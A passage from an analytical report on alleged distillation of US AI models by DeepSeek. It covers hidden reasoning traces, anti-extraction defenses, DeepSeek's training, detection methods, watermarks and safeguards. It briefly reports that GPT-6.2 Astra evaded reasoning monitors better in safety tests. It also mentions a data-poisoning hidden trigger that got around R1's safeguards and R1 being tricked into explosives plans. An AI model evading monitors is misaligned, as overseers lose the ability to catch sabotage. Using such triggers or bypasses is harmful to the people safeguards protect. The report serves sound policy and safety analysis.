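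The November changes closed off unofficial ways to see the models' reasoning, which some honest customers may have used for supervision. They didn't remove access OpenAI had previously offered, because it had hidden its models' full reasoning traces since long before GPT-6.2. O'Shei objects to the whole practice of treating reasoning as a trade secret.

OpenAI's tests of its own models give this objection some support. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's safety report on the two models, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that monitors can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape when they see both the reasoning and the actions. A customer who sees only a summary has less evidence than OpenAI does. But in some of the tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Full traces would therefore help customers catch some problems, but wouldn't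 be enough on their own.

The companies mainly respond by repeating their February argument that copied models may lack the originals' safeguards. Anthropic now cites Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, which it says distilled the cybersecurity skills of leading US models. OpenAI adds that its models should still answer ordinary requests for an explanation.

This is a good reason not to give full traces to everyone, but it doesn't make agents easier to supervise. Customers can reduce the risk in other ways, such as requiring a person to approve every deletion. That protects the backups in the example above, but it slows the agent down and requires someone to have listed the dangerous actions beforehand.

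The defenses can also make software more expensive to run. Many agent programs shorten old messages to save money, for example by cutting a 5,000-line error log to its last 50 lines. With GPT-6.2, such a change makes the API discard all the reasoning that followed. If an agent has completed 40 steps, with 2,000 tokens of reasoning in each, and its software then trims the log from step 5, the model loses the reasoning from the next 35 steps, or 70,000 tokens. It may have to redo some of that reasoning, which takes more time and money, and its answers may get worse.

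OpenAI advises developers to add to the conversation without changing what is already there. If a conversation gets too long, they can compress it with OpenAI's own tool, which keeps the reasoning that comes afterward. This avoids much of the drawback for developers, but they have to rewrite working software and become more dependent on OpenAI's tools.

Anthropic acknowledges similar drawbacks. Some developers have to update their software to work with its new limits on editing, and a few honest customers will have requests blocked by mistake. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out that those customers may have to pay for a request that Claude never answered.

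Even a false alarm rate of 0.1% can matter, because an agent can make hundreds of requests in one job. If each request had an independent 0.1% chance of being blocked by mistake, a job of 200 requests would have about an 18% chance of at least one mistaken block. Anthropic says the true rate is lower, and the mistakes probably aren't spread evenly. Most customers may never see one, but a company that sells software for checking an AI model's reasoning could run into them every day.

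## How much DeepSeek gained from US models

The new defenses burden honest customers, and whether that burden is justified depends partly on how much distillers gain. For DeepSeek, there are three separate questions: whether its employees collected the outputs of US models, whether DeepSeek trained on those outputs, and how much the training improved its models.

The US companies' logs are evidence only about whether DeepSeek collected their models' outputs. In the most specific evidence from these logs, Anthropic traced accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. An investigator would need DeepSeek's training records or a reliable test of the finished model to find out whether it trained on the outputs. Measuring the benefit is harder still, because someone would have to train the same model with and without the collected outputs, as OpenAI did with a student model of its own. Only DeepSeek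 could do this properly for V3 or R1.

Jacob Klein of Anthropic told Fox News, "What we can say with confidence is they distilled us at scale." He also called the Chinese companies' gains "meaningful" and "substantial", though Anthropic couldn't quantify them precisely. Anthropic's logs support his claim about the scale of the distillation much better than his claim about the gains.

### What DeepSeek has said about its training data

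In its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek wrote that it trained V3's base model, which had learned to continue text but not yet to answer questions, only on ordinary web pages and e-books. DeepSeek acknowledged that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. It said it had not intentionally added such text in the final phase of this training.

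DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning alone to turn the base model into an experimental reasoning model, R1-Zero. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and a program rewarded attempts that reached the right answer in the required format. Training strengthened or weakened each attempt according to how its reward $r_i$ compared with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

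If 4 of the 16 attempts get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, each successful attempt is assigned a value of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The method needs questions with known answers, but not worked solutions from a teacher model. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a difficult US mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek had people and language models rewrite a few thousand of its correct solutions before using them to start R1's training. It later added about 600,000 correct reasoning examples from an intermediate version of R1 and about 200,000 other examples, some of them reused from V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) attributes V3's reasoning examples to an internal version of R1. For V3's training on creative writing and simple questions, DeepSeek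 used answers from its older model V2.5 and had people check them.

By DeepSeek's account, OpenAI's text reached V3 and R1 only through the web. But DeepSeek doesn't identify every model it used. It names V3 as the model that polished the few thousand starting examples, but says only that "an LLM" rewrote some of them at an earlier step. It also doesn't say which model wrote the answers in its safety training data. Such omissions are common in AI papers and aren't suspicious in themselves, but they leave open whether a US model contributed.

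DeepSeek told the scientists who reviewed its R1 paper for *Nature* that the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. That denial doesn't cover Claude, or OpenAI's 2025 allegation that DeepSeek used OpenAI's models to grade and filter data. The paper partly addresses grading, since it names V3 as the judge that compared answers and checked some solutions.

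One of the reviewers, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, couldn't be completely sure that R1 had not trained on OpenAI's examples, but thought other labs' attempts to replicate R1 showed that DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without them. Those attempts are good evidence that DeepSeek didn't need to distill OpenAI's reasoning, but not that it didn't do so. DeepSeek has not published the training data, so nobody outside the company can check.

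Mahmood read the R1 paper very differently, telling the House committee that it described how DeepSeek had used "external data" to improve R1. Mahmood also cited the paper for the estimate that DeepSeek had collected a few thousand samples. The paper does describe a few thousand starting examples but attributes them to R1-Zero. If the estimate comes from that passage, it isn't evidence of distillation from a US model.

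### Why V3 called itself ChatGPT

Mahmood's other evidence was that V3 often called itself ChatGPT. A model trained on ChatGPT's answers could pick up the name, but so could a model trained on web pages. A base model learns to continue "I am a language model called" with whatever name usually follows in its training text, and by 2024 that name was likely to be ChatGPT.

The evidence therefore supports distillation only weakly. As a made-up example, suppose 60% of models distilled from ChatGPT would sometimes call themselves ChatGPT, and 30% of models trained only on the web would too. An investigator who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should then raise the probability of distillation from 50% to 67%. Researchers could estimate the real percentages by checking how often models that nobody suspects of distillation, trained on web pages from the same period, make the same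 mistake.

A model that gives its own name could still have been distilled from another model. Developers can replace "ChatGPT" with another name in the collected answers before training on them. They can also teach a model its name directly, and DeepSeek's fine-tuning data for R1 included examples about the model's identity.

Mahmood's testimony gives an example of web text affecting a DeepSeek model. In 2025 a researcher altered text in public code repositories, guessing that AI companies would collect it. According to Mahmood, DeepSeek collected the altered text, and the researcher could then use a hidden trigger to get around R1's safeguards. If one person's edits could do that, the far larger amount of ChatGPT text on the web could plausibly have led V3 to get its own name wrong.

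### Testing a finished model for its teacher

Researchers have developed more systematic tests. Most rely on a model giving a higher probability to text that resembles its training data. But every model also gives a high probability to simple, predictable text.

This defeats many older methods. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) tested ways to tell which examples a distilled model had trained on, scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one dataset, five existing methods scored between 0.435 and 0.474, while the study's own method scored 0.855. Given one example from the training data and one from elsewhere, the new method would pick out the training example about 86% of the time. That accuracy is useful for research but too low to support an accusation based on a single example.

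Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compared a model with an earlier version of itself. The researchers, one of whom works at OpenAI, measured how much less surprising each possible teacher's text had become:

$$f = \ell_R - \ell_S$$

Here $\ell_R$ is the earlier version's average loss per token on the teacher's text, and $\ell_S$ is the later version's. Suppose the loss on GPT's answers falls from 1.4 to 0.9, while the loss on Llama's answers falls from 1.0 to 0.8. GPT is the more likely teacher, because the loss fell by 0.5 on its text and only 0.2 on Llama's. Comparing only the later version's losses would point to Llama, because the loss on its text is still lower.

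To check the method, Rawat and colleagues distilled small models from three known teachers, kept the 19 students that had improved, and tested whether the method could pick the right teacher from four candidates. Likelihood scores identified the right teacher every time when the earlier version was used for comparison. Without it, they were right for 29% of the students of one Llama model and for none of the other students.

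This approach suits R1 in one respect, because using V3's base model as the earlier version would largely cancel out anything it had already learned from ChatGPT text on the web. But the success rate is for students whose training ended with imitating a single teacher. R1's training ended with reinforcement learning, and the US agencies accuse DeepSeek of using a dozen teachers, so the method may not be as accurate for R1. The study also looked at models already in use, and found that R1 was the candidate teacher that best matched QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba.

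Before accusing a developer of distillation, an investigator needs to know how often the test would flag an innocent one. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, designed a test to control that rate. They trained 50 small models on a teacher's reasoning and 50 on reference answers that didn't come from the teacher, then measured how well each model predicted the teacher's reasoning on 500 questions. When they used only one question and a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of the independent cases, the test caught fewer than 10% of the distilled ones.

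A single question provides little evidence of distillation, but combining the evidence from all 500 completely separated the distilled models from the comparison models. The test detected every distilled model at a false alarm rate of about 2%, roughly the lowest rate measurable with 50 comparison models. When the distiller paraphrased the teacher's reasoning before training, the evidence was weaker, but the test still detected the student at a 5% false alarm rate.

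OpenAI could in principle run such a test on R1. It would need the questions that the suspected distiller asked, which it has if it identified the right accounts. The test works best with the suspect's token probabilities, which anyone can get for R1 by downloading the model. But Chen and Du used a student with about 3 billion parameters, while V3 and R1 have 671 billion, so training 100 comparison models of that size would be very expensive. The comparison models must also go through the same training as the suspect, and OpenAI doesn't know exactly how DeepSeek trained R1.

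A provider can make future tests easier by marking its outputs. A watermark slightly changes a model's choice of words, leaving a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. *TextSeal* (2026) found that student models trained on watermarked reasoning picked up a detectable trace of the pattern and still improved at mathematics. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) proposes another kind of mark, with a statistical test meant to keep false accusations rare. Neither method can show whether DeepSeek trained on unmarked answers in 2024. Rawat and colleagues point out that further training can also weaken or remove a watermark.

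### How far 150,000 exchanges would go

In February 2026, Anthropic attributed over 150,000 Claude exchanges to DeepSeek. For scale, DeepSeek trained R1 on 804,745 supervised examples averaging about 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. The Claude exchanges may have come too late to be used for R1.

| Assumed tokens per exchange | Total from 150,000 exchanges | Compared with R1's supervised data |
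|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 150 million | 3.5% |
| 5,355 (R1's average) | 803 million | 19% |
| 25,000 | 3.75 billion | 87% |

The last row uses the top of the range that Lambert assumed for Moonshot and MiniMax, whose agent tasks produce long exchanges. DeepSeek mostly wanted reasoning and grades, so the first two rows are more realistic. Even 803 million tokens would be about 0.005% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V3's base model. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million attempts of its own during reinforcement learning, and Claude's answers couldn't have replaced those.

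Small amounts of data can still have large effects. After training on only the few thousand starting examples, an early version of R1 scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.6% for the base model. Those examples came from a model built on the same base, so they may have been easier to learn from than Claude's answers would be. But the result is a reason to be cautious about Lambert's prediction that 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect.

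The amount may also have become much larger. At 5,000 tokens each, the 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic counted in two weeks of July 2026 would total about 60 billion tokens, 14 times R1's supervised data. Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3 with a supervised dataset of 20 billion tokens, wrote in Interconnects that making that dataset ten times larger would be very reasonable. If DeepSeek used a collection as large as July's for a later model, it could therefore matter a great deal.

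### Does distillation explain the lag?

The NSA, CISA and FBI give distillation the largest role. They call it the core of the Chinese companies' model development and say it significantly shortens development time and reduces costs. The scale of the campaigns isn't enough to prove either claim, and most of the US models on the agencies' list came out too late to have helped with the original V3 and R1.

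Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to the research group Epoch AI. Mahmood argued that independent innovation would be "highly unlikely" to produce such a consistent lag, while distillation would do so naturally. This is plausible, because a distiller has to wait for a new US model, collect its answers and train on them. But Mahmood acknowledged that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

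The gap has not been as steady as the average suggests. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, uses Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. By its approximate figures, the US lead fell from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, then grew to 9 by November 2025. A constant lag in months could produce a changing gap in points if the pace of US progress varied. But causes other than distillation could also keep Chinese developers a few months behind, such as limited access to chips or the time it takes to reproduce what a US company has shown to be possible. The agencies also trace the campaigns back only to "at least late 2024", while the seven-month average starts in 2023. SCSP itself warns that "convergence does not establish causation".

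Toner thinks distillation clearly helps Chinese companies but is unlikely to be the only or main reason they keep up. She reasons that a developer needs algorithms, computing hardware and training data, and that distillation mainly supplies the data and can't deliver a whole model. She considers several other factors at least as important, including real innovation by Chinese researchers.

Fudan University makes a similar point, citing DeepSeek's designs for making large models cheaper to run. V3, for example, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. GPT-4o's answers contain no instructions for building such a network, so DeepSeek's engineers deserve credit for it, though they could still have trained it partly on those answers.

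Lambert expects the benefit to vary greatly from skill to skill. He wrote in Interconnects that a developer with no good way to train a skill can get a "massive" improvement by quickly distilling the best model at it, while one that already trains the skill well gains much less. He also doubts that a distilled model must remain worse than the model it learned from. He recalls that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet so well from versions of Opus.

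Lambert's view fits what DeepSeek has published. Reinforcement learning had already made R1-Zero good at mathematics, so DeepSeek had less to gain there. But DeepSeek listed tool use and software engineering among R1's weaknesses, and Lambert considered Claude especially useful for training agents in early 2026. If DeepSeek did train on Claude's answers, the largest improvements would probably be in its later agents rather than in R1's mathematics.

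### Whether safeguards survive distillation

US companies also warn that distilled models lack their teachers' safeguards. Just Security cites research suggesting that distillation can weaken a model's restraints while leaving much of its ability intact. This could happen because a student trained by imitation learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training data include refusals, and someone who collects 50,000 solutions to programming problems has little reason to include any. Some safeguards are also separate from the teacher model. For example, a classifier that blocks questions about biological weapons runs on the provider's servers, so the student can't learn it from ordinary answers.

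A developer can add its own safeguards after distillation. DeepSeek trained a separate model on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe, then used it to score the safety of R1's answers during training. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the company rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, similar to that of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is one of the models that the US agencies say DeepSeek distilled. It rated R1's safety higher with DeepSeek's risk control system added.

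DeepSeek gave its own model this rating, however, and it acknowledged serious weaknesses. It wrote that people could trick R1 into producing plans for making explosives, and that R1's reasoning ability could make those plans more practical. Anyone who downloads R1 can also run it without DeepSeek's risk control system, or train it further in ways that weaken its built-in protections.

None of this shows that distillation caused the weaknesses. A developer that does little safety training will get an unsafe model whether its data come from Claude, the web or paid experts. To isolate the effect of distillation, researchers would need to train one copy of a model on a teacher's outputs and another on equally useful data from elsewhere, then give both the same safety training. Downloadable models are easy to modify whether or not they were distilled. Distillation adds to that danger mainly by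 making them more capable, so the size of the risk, like that of the commercial harm, depends on how much the US models' answers helped, which is unknown.
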